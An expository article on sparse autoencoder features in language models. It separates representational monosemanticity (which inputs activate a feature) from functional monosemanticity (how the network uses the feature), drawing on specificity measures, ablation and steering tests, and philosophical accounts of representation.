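# Representational and functional definitions of feature monosemanticity

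## Sparse autoencoder features and the word "monosemantic"

A part of a neural network is monosemantic when it stands for one concept, such as Arabic script, and polysemantic when it stands for several unrelated ones. Researchers use both terms in mechanistic interpretability, which analyzes a trained network's internal numbers to work out how it produces its outputs. Such an explanation needs parts with stable meanings. Individual neurons are the obvious candidates, but they mostly lack stable meanings. Since 2023, many researchers have instead used a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rewrite the first one's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

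But "stands for" can mean that the part is active for one concept (the representational sense) or that the rest of the network uses it as one concept (the functional sense). A part can meet one condition without meeting the other.

### Activation vectors, directions and logits

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A final step turns the logits into probabilities. Before that, the model processes the text through a stack of layers, and at each layer and token position it computes a list of numbers called the activation vector. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) analyzed a layer of a very small model from the AI company Anthropic. The activation vector they studied has 512 entries, one for each neuron in the layer.

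A list of 512 numbers is also an arrow in a 512-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern of numbers that an activation vector can contain more or less of. A standard example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", as if gender had its own direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) generalises from such cases. On this account, each concept has a direction, and an activation vector is roughly the sum of the directions of all the concepts present, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. A neuron is then the special case of a direction along one axis.

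The model's last step computes the logits by multiplying the final activation vector by a table of weights called the unembedding matrix. Adding a direction to that vector therefore raises the logits of some tokens and lowers those of others. A direction added earlier in the network affects the logits less directly, because every later layer can transform what it receives.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

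Some neurons in image models detect curves and little else. But Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in their model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. An earlier example is a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that is active for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Someone who knows only that such a neuron is active knows little about the input.

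The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension, and a network can give each concept one of those. The drawback is interference, in which a concept that is present looks like a faint trace of every other concept whose direction overlaps with its own. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) gives a lower bound on the worst overlap among $\nu$ directions in $m$ dimensions, $\sqrt{(\nu-m)/(m(\nu-1))}$. For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, the bound is about 0.04, on a scale where 1 means identical. Interference can therefore be low, provided that concepts are sparse, with only a few present at a time. Elhage and colleagues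 studied the effect of sparsity in toy networks that had to fit five concepts into two dimensions. When the concepts were usually present, the network represented only the two most important. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it represented all five, in the shape of a pentagon. Real models seem to use superposition too, since Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in four families of open language models.

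Neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that a network can represent its concepts in orthogonal directions and still have polysemantic neurons if those directions don't align with the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single neuron that can only be on or off. Four equally likely, mutually exclusive concepts, A to D, each call for a different next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token correctly and otherwise has to guess among three, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.8. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss falls to $\ln 2$, about 0.7, so training favors the polysemantic neuron. Because of this argument and failed attempts to train networks with monosemantic neurons,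 they chose to leave the network as it is and look for its concepts after training.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) carries out that search. It takes activation vectors $\mathbf{x}$ from a network whose own weights stay fixed. Its first half, the encoder, computes one number for each entry in the dictionary:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+b_i\big)$$

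Here, a feature is an entry in the dictionary, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is its activation. (The word is used more loosely elsewhere. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and did not commit firmly to any of them.) The vector $\mathbf{w}_i$ holds the encoder weights of feature $i$, the number $b_i$ acts as a threshold, and $\mathbf{b}_d$ is a constant vector that the decoder adds back. ReLU replaces any negative number with zero, so the feature is off unless the activation vector points far enough along $\mathbf{w}_i$. This cut-off matters when two sparse concepts share a single dimension. Shi and colleagues note that, in this case, a readout with a ReLU recovers nearly all of the variance in both concepts as they become sparser, while any purely linear readout misses at least half.

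The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum of directions:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

If only features 7 and 90 are active on some token, with activations 5 and 1.2, the rebuilt vector is $\mathbf{b}_d + 5\,\mathbf{d}_7 + 1.2\,\mathbf{d}_{90}$. Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss small on average:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

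The squared error pushes the reconstruction towards the original. Minimizing it alone would not be useful, because a dictionary with more entries than there are neurons could copy each neuron into its own entry. The sum on the right prevents this by penalizing activation, so that the SAE has to reconstruct the original with few active features, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Bricken and colleagues also fix the length of each $\mathbf{d}_i$ at 1. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking all its activations and lengthening the directions to match.

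They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and looked most closely at one with 4,096. The method has changed little since. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses the same encoder, decoder and two-part loss, and the variants that *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) lists mostly alter the ReLU or replace the penalty with a hard cap on the number of active features.

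The standard loss has no term for what the later layers do with $\mathbf{x}$, and none for concepts. Its sparsity term limits how many features are active at once but doesn't specify what each of them is active for. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) nevertheless calls the encoder's outputs "monosemantic features" in the sentence that introduces the equation. This usage is common, but it describes what people hope to get from the SAE. One still has to check whether a given feature is monosemantic in either sense.

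### When a feature is active and what it adds

Each feature has encoder weights $\mathbf{w}_i$, which determine when it is active, and a decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, which it adds to the activation vector. The decoder direction is therefore what later layers receive from the feature.

A feature's encoder weights and decoder direction need not match. Autoencoders often use the same weights for encoding and decoding, but Bricken and colleagues let the two differ and found that they diverged during training. Their clearest example is a group of three features for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The three decoder directions are similar, but the encoder weights are shifted away from each other, which helps keep each feature from activating on the other features' strings. The features therefore respond to different strings but pass nearly the same output to later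 layers. In a replication published as a comment on the same paper, the outside researcher Neel Nanda found that the median cosine similarity between a feature's encoder weights and its decoder direction in another small model was only 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. Nanda's explanation is that the encoder has to *detect* a concept without confusing it with its neighbours, whereas the decoder has to *represent* it.

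To find out what a feature means, researchers can collect the inputs that activate it most or intervene along its decoder direction (*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, 2026). The two methods sometimes give different answers. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) show a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition but makes the model more likely to write about war. Together, the inputs and the effect on output suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", so a label based on only one of them would have been misleading.

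There are two standard interventions. Ablation sets a feature's activation to zero. The experimenter runs the network up to the layer in question, replaces $\mathbf{x}$ with $\mathbf{x} - f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$ at every token, and lets the remaining layers run as usual; whatever changes in the logits is the feature's contribution on that text. (Everything else in the vector stays put, including the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct.)

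Steering raises the activation instead, often far above its natural range. Bricken and colleagues prompted their model with the numbers from 1 to 10, held a feature for Arabic script at its highest observed value, and sampled the continuation to see whether it fitted their interpretation of the feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that the steering strength is hard to choose because a setting strong enough to have an effect may also ruin the output.

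Ablation shows a feature's effects only where the feature was already active. Steering activates it in texts where it would have been inactive, at strengths the network may never produce on its own. A feature can therefore appear monosemantic under one test but not the other.

### One concept, several uses

The ambiguity in "stands for" appears in how researchers define the opposite term. Bricken and colleagues (2023) wrote that polysemantic neurons "respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, another Anthropic study, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) wrote that such neurons "perform many different functions that are seemingly unrelated". The first definition concerns a neuron's inputs and the second its functions, a difference that would not matter if unrelated inputs always went with unrelated functions.

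Representational and functional monosemanticity do not always go together. A feature may be active for one concept while the network uses it in several ways, or active in seemingly unrelated situations while the network uses it for one thing. Lindsey and colleagues found an example of each in how Claude 3.5 Haiku does arithmetic. (Their features come from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce what a layer computes instead of the vector it starts from.) When the model works out (4 + 5) * 3, the features for "4 + 5" push it towards answering 9, but they also feed circuits that use 9 as a step towards 27, so the same features support two competing answers.

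The reverse case is a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. It is active on plain sums, in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. One citation is to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of publication is 1959 plus the volume number, or 1995. In all these places, the model uses the feature to predict a number ending in 5. When the researchers swapped it for the feature that adds 9 to 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

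| | One use later in the network | Several uses later in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Active for one concept | The Arabic-script feature, which makes Arabic-script tokens more likely | The "4 + 5" features, which push towards the answer 9 and also supply 9 as an intermediate step |
| Active for several concepts | The "6 + 9" feature, active in sums, citations and astronomical tables, which predicts a final 5 | A neuron active on a mix of non-English languages, which favours Russian and Korean tokens among others |

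The top right cell is the troublesome one for SAEs, because a feature there looks monosemantic however its inputs are inspected. Such features occur in practice. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *From Isolation to Entanglement* that most SAE features in their tests were sensitive to only one concept, but that steering one of them often shifted several concepts.

It is less clear whether the "6 + 9" feature belongs in the bottom left cell, because how many concepts a feature encodes depends partly on which descriptions the observer thinks to try. Someone who sorted its activating texts by topic would probably call it polysemantic, while someone who noticed the hidden addition would say it had detected a single concept all along and move it up a row.

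Even when a feature has "one concept, one use", the concept and the use may not match, as the feature for business rivalry and war shows. Some features may have no use at all. Shi and colleagues warn that the network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well in words.

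## Two definitions stated precisely

Representational monosemanticity concerns which inputs activate a feature, so two conditional probabilities can express it. Functional monosemanticity concerns how removing the feature affects the output.

### Active for one concept

Let $C$ be the set of tokens in some body of text at which a concept is present, such as every token in a French passage. Feature $j$ is active at a token when $f_j(\mathbf{x})>0$. Two proportions describe how well the feature matches the concept:

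$$\text{specificity}=P(C\mid f_j>0)\qquad\qquad \text{sensitivity}=P(f_j>0\mid C)$$

Specificity is the share of the feature's active tokens on which the concept is present, and sensitivity is the share of the concept's tokens on which the feature is active. Statisticians call the first quantity precision, and in medicine "specificity" instead means the share of healthy people who test negative. Researchers who want to ignore faint activations can count a feature as active only above a threshold higher than zero, which changes both numbers.

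High specificity rules out polysemanticity. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens and 950 of them are French. At most 50 can then belong to a concept that never occurs in French text, such as Korean script. The specificities for two concepts that never occur together can't add up to more than 1, so if one is near 1, the other must be near 0. High sensitivity doesn't rule out polysemanticity, because a feature that is active on every token has a sensitivity of 1 for French, Korean and everything else. A feature that is active only on French recipes has low sensitivity for French, because it misses most French text, but it isn't polysemantic.

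When two concepts occur together, a feature for one can also activate on text containing the other. If a tenth of French text is legal, a perfect French feature has a specificity of 0.1 for legal text, even though it has nothing to do with law. Evidence of a second concept would have to come from activations that the first doesn't explain, such as those on English legal text.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, draw the same distinction with sets. They treat a concept as a set of data points and compare it with the set of inputs that activate a feature. A feature detects a concept if it is active on essentially all of the concept's members, and separates the concept if it is also inactive on everything else. A polysemantic feature can detect concepts, like the unit in their illustration that covers both tigers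 and cars, but separation rules out polysemanticity because a feature's set of activating inputs can't equal two different concepts. They also prove when a single ReLU feature can separate a concept. Roughly, a flat boundary must put all the activation vectors with the concept on one side and all the others on the other.

High specificity rules out polysemanticity, but it is hard to reach for rare concepts because real features separate concepts only to a degree. Suppose a concept is present on 1 token in 1,000, and a feature is active on all of those tokens and on 1% of the rest. In 100,000 tokens, the feature is active on 100 tokens with the concept and 999 without it, so its specificity is only 9%. This doesn't show that the feature is polysemantic, since the 999 could be scattered noise instead of a second concept.

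Some scores don't require a named concept. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) describes one for image models, the MonoSemanticity score. A separate model turns each image that activates the feature into a vector, and the score is a weighted average of the similarities between those vectors, so it is high when the images resemble each other. The score is still a representational measure, because it would stay the same if every later layer of the network changed.

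### Effects in context

The idea that a unit's inputs don't reveal its function is older than language models. In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) trained a network to infer the curvature of surfaces from shading in images. Its units developed receptive fields (the input patterns to which a unit responds) that closely resembled those of neurons in the visual cortex. Researchers commonly believed that those neurons detected edges or bars, and nobody had associated them with shading. Because receptive fields could mislead researchers, Lehky and Sejnowski argued for also studying a neuron's projective field, which is its connections to later stages of processing. An SAE feature's encoder weights determine its receptive field. Its decoder direction is only the start of its projective field, which also depends on the weights of later layers.

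The effect vector measures where those connections lead. Let $\mathbf{y}(c)$ be the list of logits that the network computes in context $c$, and $\mathbf{y}_{-j}(c)$ the list it computes in the same context with feature $j$ ablated. Then

$$\mathbf{e}_j(c)=\mathbf{y}_{-j}(c)-\mathbf{y}(c)$$

A negative entry means that the feature was raising that token's logit. Functional monosemanticity is a condition on these vectors across all contexts in which the feature is active.

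A network with two coordinates shows how this differs from specificity. Coordinate $x_1$ is 1 on French text and 0 elsewhere, and $x_2$ is 1 on legal text and 0 elsewhere. Two later components, called readers, take these coordinates as input. Reader A copies $x_1$ and promotes French words. Reader B computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.8x_1+0.6x_2-1)$ and promotes formal wording. The readers' outputs stand in for logits.

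| Text | $x_1, x_2$ | Reader A | Reader B | Effect of ablating the French feature on (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, not legal | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| English, legal | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| French, not legal | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | (−1, 0) |
| French, legal | 1, 1 | 1 | 0.4 | (−1, −0.4) |

The French feature encodes its concept perfectly, with a specificity and a sensitivity of 1, but it has two uses. Ablating it lowers reader A by 1 on all French text and reader B by 0.4 on French legal text only. Replacing reader B with another component would change these effects but not the feature's specificity or sensitivity.

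The example also shows that summarizing effects can hide a use. If one French text in twenty is legal, the average effect on reader B over all French text is −0.02, which looks negligible beside the −1 for reader A. The two nonzero effect vectors also have a cosine similarity of 0.93, so they could be mistaken for a single effect with a little noise.

Steering has the opposite problem. On non-legal French text, reader B stays at zero as long as $x_1$ is below 1.25, and $x_1$ never exceeds 1 on natural text. If an experimenter raises $x_1$ to 5, reader B outputs 3, more than seven times its output on French legal text. The steered network would then write formally in a casual French message, although the French feature never has that effect on casual text at its natural strength.

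### How finely to divide concepts

Suppose a feature is active on question marks and exclamation marks, and every downstream component that reads it uses it as a sign that the sentence has ended. One component promotes a capital letter, and another promotes words that often open sentences. If 60% of the feature's activations fall on question marks and 40% on exclamation marks, its specificity is 0.6 for the first and 0.4 for the second, so it looks polysemantic in the representational sense. It looks monosemantic in the functional sense because ablating it has the same effect after either mark.

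But "a mark other than a full stop that ends a sentence" is also a concept, and under that description the feature has a specificity and a sensitivity of 1. Under the simpler description "end of a sentence", its specificity is still 1, but its sensitivity is low because most sentences end with a full stop. The same feature has different sensitivities because the descriptions differ in grain, meaning how finely the observer divides the inputs. Someone could likewise split French into prose and verse and count two concepts where the example above had one.

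Zhang and colleagues accept this consequence. In their framework, the set of inputs that activates a unit is itself a concept, so a unit is polysemantic only relative to human vocabulary. They cite Hewitt and colleagues, who argue that machines have concepts people have no names for, and Cammarata, who argues that seemingly polysemantic neurons often detect a single coherent pattern. But if any set of inputs can count as a concept, every feature is monosemantic by definition. A measured specificity is therefore informative only alongside the list of concepts the researcher considered. Scores based on similarity have the same limitation, because they depend on which inputs have similar vectors in the separate model, and question marks and exclamation marks may or may not.

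Comparing effects partly solves the grain problem. If no reader responds differently to the two marks, the distinction matters to people but doesn't change what the network does with the feature. A researcher can show this by comparing effect vectors, without naming any concept. But the problem returns as soon as the researcher describes the effects in words. "Promotes capital letters" and "promotes sentence openers" might be two uses, or both might be parts of starting a new sentence.

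### One concept with many consequences

The main objection to the functional definition is that one concept normally has many uses. Whether a passage is French affects its vocabulary, accents, quotation marks and forms of address, and a network that used this information to predict only one of these would predict French badly. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists think about representation, treats multiple uses as an advantage. An internal state that indicates a cat from any angle, or by sight, touch or sound, is more usable partly because it can be used for many functions. A definition that allowed only one use would exclude the concepts that are most useful to a network.

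Whether the objection succeeds depends on what "uses the feature as one concept" requires. The strictest interpretation requires constant effects, meaning that the feature's effect vector is the same in every context where the feature is equally active. The French feature fails this test because of reader B, and almost any nonlinear reader could cause the same failure. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) turns the requirement into the measurable question of how comparable a feature's effects are when experimenters intervene on it in different contexts. The answer can be a matter of degree, since a feature could make a coherent contribution without pushing the logits in one shared direction. Constant effects also don't guarantee a single concept, because a neuron that raised the logits of Russian and Korean tokens by the same amount in every context would pass the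 test.

A less rigid reading requires only that a feature's effects be confined to its own concept, so the effect vector may vary with context. This excludes the Russian and Korean neuron. It also excludes the French feature if formality is a separate concept, because ablating the feature makes French legal text less formal as well as less French. Researchers can measure this selectivity with concept-separation scores such as DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness). They need a list of concepts for the outputs to do so, which means the grain problem applies here as well. Someone who regarded formal wording as part of writing good French would say that the French feature meets this definition.

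On the most permissive reading, the feature has to behave as a single variable in a causal model of the network, and the variable may have any number of consequences. In the example, let $F$ be 1 if the text is French and $L$ be 1 if it is legal. The model is then

$$A=F,\qquad B=0.4\,F\,L$$

The model gives the correct outputs for all four kinds of text, even after ablation of either feature. Both consequences of $F$ follow from the same fact about the text. Likewise, the features for "4 + 5" that Lindsey and colleagues found can stand for one variable that has the value 9 and two consequences. Researchers can check such a model with interchange interventions, which replace part of the network's state on one input with its value from another.

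A neuron that responds to cats and cars could still fail the test. Suppose one reader combines it with evidence of fur to identify cats, and another combines it with evidence of wheels to identify cars. If the variable means "cat", ablating the neuron should make no difference on a picture of a car, but it does. A variable that meant "cat or car" would fit, but a similarly contrived variable would fit almost any feature, so the test is informative only if the researcher fixes the variable's meaning beforehand.

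The single-variable reading resolves the objection and is closest to the functional definition, but it is the hardest to test. Constant and confined effects are easier to measure, but they are stricter conditions than the definition requires. So when steering a feature shifts several concepts, as Mueller and colleagues found, the feature's effects are not confined, but it may still be a single variable with several consequences. Strong steering may also take a feature outside the range in which the causal model holds. For example, on casual French text, the causal model's $B=0.4FL$ is zero however large $F$ becomes, but the actual reader B reaches 3 when $x_1$ is 5.

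### Information, use and error

Philosophers of cognitive science have long distinguished carrying information from being a representation. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding takes three widely endorsed criteria for representation from that literature and develops a test for each. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property.

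The test for information is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict the property from activation vectors. The mutual information between the property $Z$ and the activations $h$ is

$$I(Z;h)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid h)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property, and $H(Z\mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. The probe's expected loss can't be lower than this remaining uncertainty. A low loss therefore guarantees a certain amount of information.

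This is a much weaker condition than representational monosemanticity. Harding stresses that one set of activation vectors can carry information about several properties at once, such as whether a noun is singular and how the whole sentence parses. A successful probe for one property is therefore no reason to doubt that a probe for another would succeed. Much work on language models has produced evidence of this kind. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the probing studies of 2016 to 2019 as a rich catalogue of information present in activations, and urge care in drawing conclusions from its presence.

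The use criterion requires an intervention that makes every plausible probe less certain about the property, leaves the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged, and makes the system's output worse in the expected way. An example that Harding credits to a referee shows why the last condition matters. After "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" a probability of 1%. If the intervention removes the information about number, the two should move towards 50% each. A shift to 99% for "was" and 1% for "were" could also count as worse performance, but the singular would still be far more probable than the plural.

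Harding requires an intervention to leave other properties alone, which the effect vector does not guarantee. Setting an SAE feature to zero removes its decoder direction, and in superposition that direction may overlap with directions for other concepts, so some of the measured effect may come from those concepts. Harding suggests training probes for a range of other properties and comparing how much the intervention changes their predictions with how much random interventions of the same size do.

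Even a clean result would show only that the network uses information about French, not that it uses the feature only for French. Monosemanticity in either sense also requires uniqueness, which is not part of any of Harding's criteria.

The remaining criterion, misrepresentation, helps distinguish a mistake from a second meaning. Harding imagines that BERT, a language model from Google, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. BERT might do this because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, an intervention that makes the probes classify it as a noun should lead BERT to rate the sentence as more grammatical.

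The same reasoning applies to a French feature that is sometimes active on Catalan. Its specificity for French falls by the same amount whether its activity on Catalan is an error or is useful to the network. The feature's effects can distinguish the two cases. If the activity is an error, the downstream components that read the feature promote French words in Catalan text. Ablating the feature on Catalan text improves the network's predictions if the activity is an error and makes them worse if it is useful.

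Baker and colleagues discuss a similar hypothetical case in the brain, where a region that responds to faces also responds to electric outlets that look like faces. If we judge by correlation alone, the region represents "faces or outlets". Its response to an outlet is an error only if we assume that the region serves some purpose, such as identifying people.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts nearly the same information condition as Harding and a closely related condition on use, but drops the misrepresentation criterion. It argues that representation and misrepresentation don't explain a system's successes and failures by themselves. Harding also deliberately defines representation relative to a particular task, which the 2025 paper avoids. But without a task or some other standard of success, it is harder to say whether the French feature's activity on Catalan is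 an error.

Some philosophers hold that a representation's content depends partly on how it is used. Harding cites Ruth Millikan as one who emphasises the representation's consumer, the system that acts on it. Roughly, Millikan takes a state's content to be the condition that must hold for the consumer's response to succeed in the normal way. A standard example is the frog, whose brain responds to small dark moving spots and directs the tongue at them. The consumer is the system that catches prey, and it succeeds only if the spot is food, so on this account the content is closer to "food there" than to "dark spot there". Baker and colleagues note that researchers still debate the content of the frog's representations decades after finding the neurons involved, which shows that knowing a state's causal role may not settle its content.

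For functional monosemanticity, a consumer-based account offers a principled way to count a feature's contents. The readers of the punctuation feature all succeed when a sentence has ended, so the feature's content is that a sentence has ended, and the difference between the two marks doesn't matter. Readers A and B use the French feature differently, but both rely on it to be active when the text is French. The cat-and-car neuron has one reader that relies on it to indicate a cat and another that relies on it to indicate a car. This supports the single-variable reading, because readers must rely on the same condition but can produce different effects.

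Nicholas Shea's varitel semantics, which Harding also draws on, combines the representational and functional sides. A component represents a property if its correlation with the property helps explain how the system performs a task function, meaning a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. Neither correlation alone nor a causal effect unrelated to it is enough. Reader B produces formal wording on casual French text when $x_1$ is 5, but training never stabilised that behaviour, so on Shea's account it reveals little about what the French feature represents. Ablation on natural text is better evidence because it removes a contribution the feature was making.

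### Measuring a concept and changing it

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) give a mathematical version of the split in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. Saying that a model represents a concept as a direction may mean that a linear probe can measure the concept, or that adding a vector can change it without changing other concepts. Park and colleagues study both meanings at the end of the network, where the probability of token $y$ after text $x$ is proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y))$. Here $\lambda(x)$ is the final activation vector and $\gamma(y)$ is the token's vector in the unembedding matrix.

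*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* defines a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. Let $\gamma$ give a word's unembedding vector and $\lambda(x)$ be the embedding of the context $x$. Suppose the difference $\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})$ and the difference for every other such pair point in the same direction $\bar\gamma_W$. Given that the next word is one of the pair, the log-odds of the female word are $\alpha\,\lambda(x)^\top\bar\gamma_W$, where $\alpha>0$ depends on the pair, so the direction $\bar\gamma_W$ measures the concept.

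A direction $\bar\lambda_W$ that changes the concept has to meet a stricter condition. Adding it to the activation vector must make the female word more likely relative to the male one, and must leave the corresponding odds unchanged for every concept $Z$ that can vary independently of gender. In terms of the measurement directions, this means

$$\bar\lambda_W^\top\bar\gamma_W>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\bar\lambda_W^\top\bar\gamma_Z=0$$

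In a two-dimensional example, suppose the measurement directions are (1, 0) for gender and (0.6, 0.8) for English versus French. Adding (1, 0) to the activation vector makes the next word more likely to be female, but also more likely to be French, because the two directions overlap. Adding (0.8, −0.6) instead still raises the odds of a female word but leaves the odds of a French word unchanged, because its dot product with the language direction is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The best direction for measuring gender is thus 37 degrees away from the one that changes gender alone. This fits Neel Nanda's explanation of why an SAE feature's encoder weights and decoder direction differ. Park and colleagues prove that a suitable inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles, makes independent concepts orthogonal and converts one kind of direction into the other. In practice, they estimate it from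 the covariance of the unembedding vectors.

The measurement notion belongs with the representational definition, but it is weaker than specificity. If French text in a dataset is disproportionately about men, a gender probe trained on that dataset can also partly detect French. The direction $\bar\gamma_W$ avoids this, because it comes from word pairs that differ only in gender.

The intervention notion makes confined effects precise by specifying which other concepts have to stay the same. English-to-French and male-to-female count as independent because all four combinations exist, as in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not independent, because one word can't switch to both languages at once. Steering towards French may therefore lower the odds of Russian without violating the condition. Formality can vary independently of language, so the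 French feature in the example above violates the condition through reader B.

These results may not fully apply to SAE features. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that Park and colleagues proved their theorems only for the last layer, so the theorems don't justify claims about earlier layers. They add that word pairs don't extend naturally to some features that interest researchers, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The experimental evidence that independent concepts are orthogonal is also weaker than it looked, because even random concepts can be nearly orthogonal in a space with many dimensions.

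The last layer is a special case for the functional definition too. In Park and colleagues' model, adding a vector $\mathbf{d}$ there changes the logit of token $y$ by $\gamma(y)^\top\mathbf{d}$ whatever the text, so every direction has constant effects. A feature in an earlier layer may not have constant effects, because later layers can contain readers like B, whose response to one feature depends on which others are active.

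## What the monosemanticity papers claim and what they test

The papers that made "monosemantic" a standard term define it by what activates a feature. Most of the hoped-for benefits, such as predictable steering, depend instead on how the network uses the feature. The best-known papers test features' effects as well as their activations, but mainly for hand-picked features.

### What Bricken and colleagues asked of a feature

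In 2023, Bricken and colleagues set out three criteria for a useful dictionary. People should be able to interpret the conditions under which each feature is active. They should also be able to interpret how changing the feature affects later layers, and this effect should be consistent with those conditions. Finally, the features together should account for much of what the layer does.

The criterion about later layers is functional. A feature that was active only on Arabic script but raised the logits of cookery terms would fail it, however specific its activations were. But Bricken and colleagues don't include this criterion in the meaning of "monosemantic". They were most careful about specificity because they considered it more important for ruling out polysemanticity, which typically means activation on clearly unrelated concepts. In this usage, a feature with no effect on the output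 could still be monosemantic. So the claim that SAE features are monosemantic doesn't assume the functional definition, although much of the reason for wanting such features depends on it.

Training doesn't enforce the functional criterion either, because the loss only compares activation vectors with their reconstructions. Bricken and colleagues see this as an advantage. A feature could in theory reflect a pattern in the training text that the network never uses. Because the SAE learns its features without any information about their effects, finding that a feature has sensible effects is independent evidence that the network uses it. But this evidence covers only the features whose effects somebody has checked.

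One of their controls shows why the check matters. They shuffled the entries of each of the model's weight matrices, which destroyed what the model had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. Many of the new features were active on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". By their activations, these features are as monosemantic as anyone could ask, yet they come from a network that can't do anything useful with them. (The remaining features were active on seemingly arbitrary mixtures of contexts, unlike those of the trained model.)

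### The Arabic-script feature

For their detailed tests, Bricken and colleagues chose four features whose concepts a computer can recognise: Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64. They gave each string $s$ a score,

$$\log\frac{P(s\mid\text{context})}{P(s)}$$

which is positive if the string is more likely in, say, Arabic text than in the training data as a whole.

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic-script feature is active, so the feature is about 620 times as specific as one that activated at random. Specificity increases with activation strength. Only 25% of the tokens that barely activate the feature are Arabic, compared with 98% of those that push its activation above 5.

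Sensitivity is lower, because the feature misses the common prefix "al-", where another Arabic feature is active instead, and usually responds only to the second token when the model splits an Arabic character into two. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and the Arabic score is 0.74, which reflects both kinds of error. The correlation is 0.8 for the DNA feature, 0.55 for the Hebrew feature and 0.38 for the base64 feature. The base64 correlation is low partly because the score also counts hexadecimal strings, which have a separate feature.

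Bricken and colleagues then tested the Arabic feature's effects in three ways. They began with its logit weights, a list of how much the feature raises or lowers each token's logit per unit of activation:

$$\mathbf{v}_i=\mathbf{d}_i\,W_{\text{down}}\,\pi\,L\,W_{\text{unembed}}$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder direction, written as a row, and $W_{\text{down}}$ converts neuron activations into the layer's output. $\pi$ and $L$ approximate a normalization step by subtracting the mean and rescaling, and $W_{\text{unembed}}$ is the unembedding matrix. Most tokens have weights near zero, but a small, separate group of Arabic characters and fragments of them has much higher weights.

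Logit weights can overstate a feature's importance. For example, the feature might be active only where other features have already made Arabic tokens extremely unlikely, so that raising their logits has almost no effect. Ablation on real text rules this out. In a short passage where the feature was active on every token, removing it worsened the model's prediction of every token in Arabic script and improved its prediction of the full stop. Across the passages examined, the only tokens the feature made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. In the last test, the steering experiment on the numbers from 1 to 10, the sampled text again matched the interpretation.

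The DNA feature's effects on the model's predictions revealed a mistake in its activation score. DNA sequences often begin with the marker 5'-, as in 5'-TCT, and the feature is already active at the end of this marker. That activity is scored as an error because the marker isn't DNA. But when Bricken and colleagues ablated the feature, the model got worse at predicting the letters that follow, so the activity was useful to the network. The same reasoning would distinguish an error from a second use when a French feature is active on Catalan.

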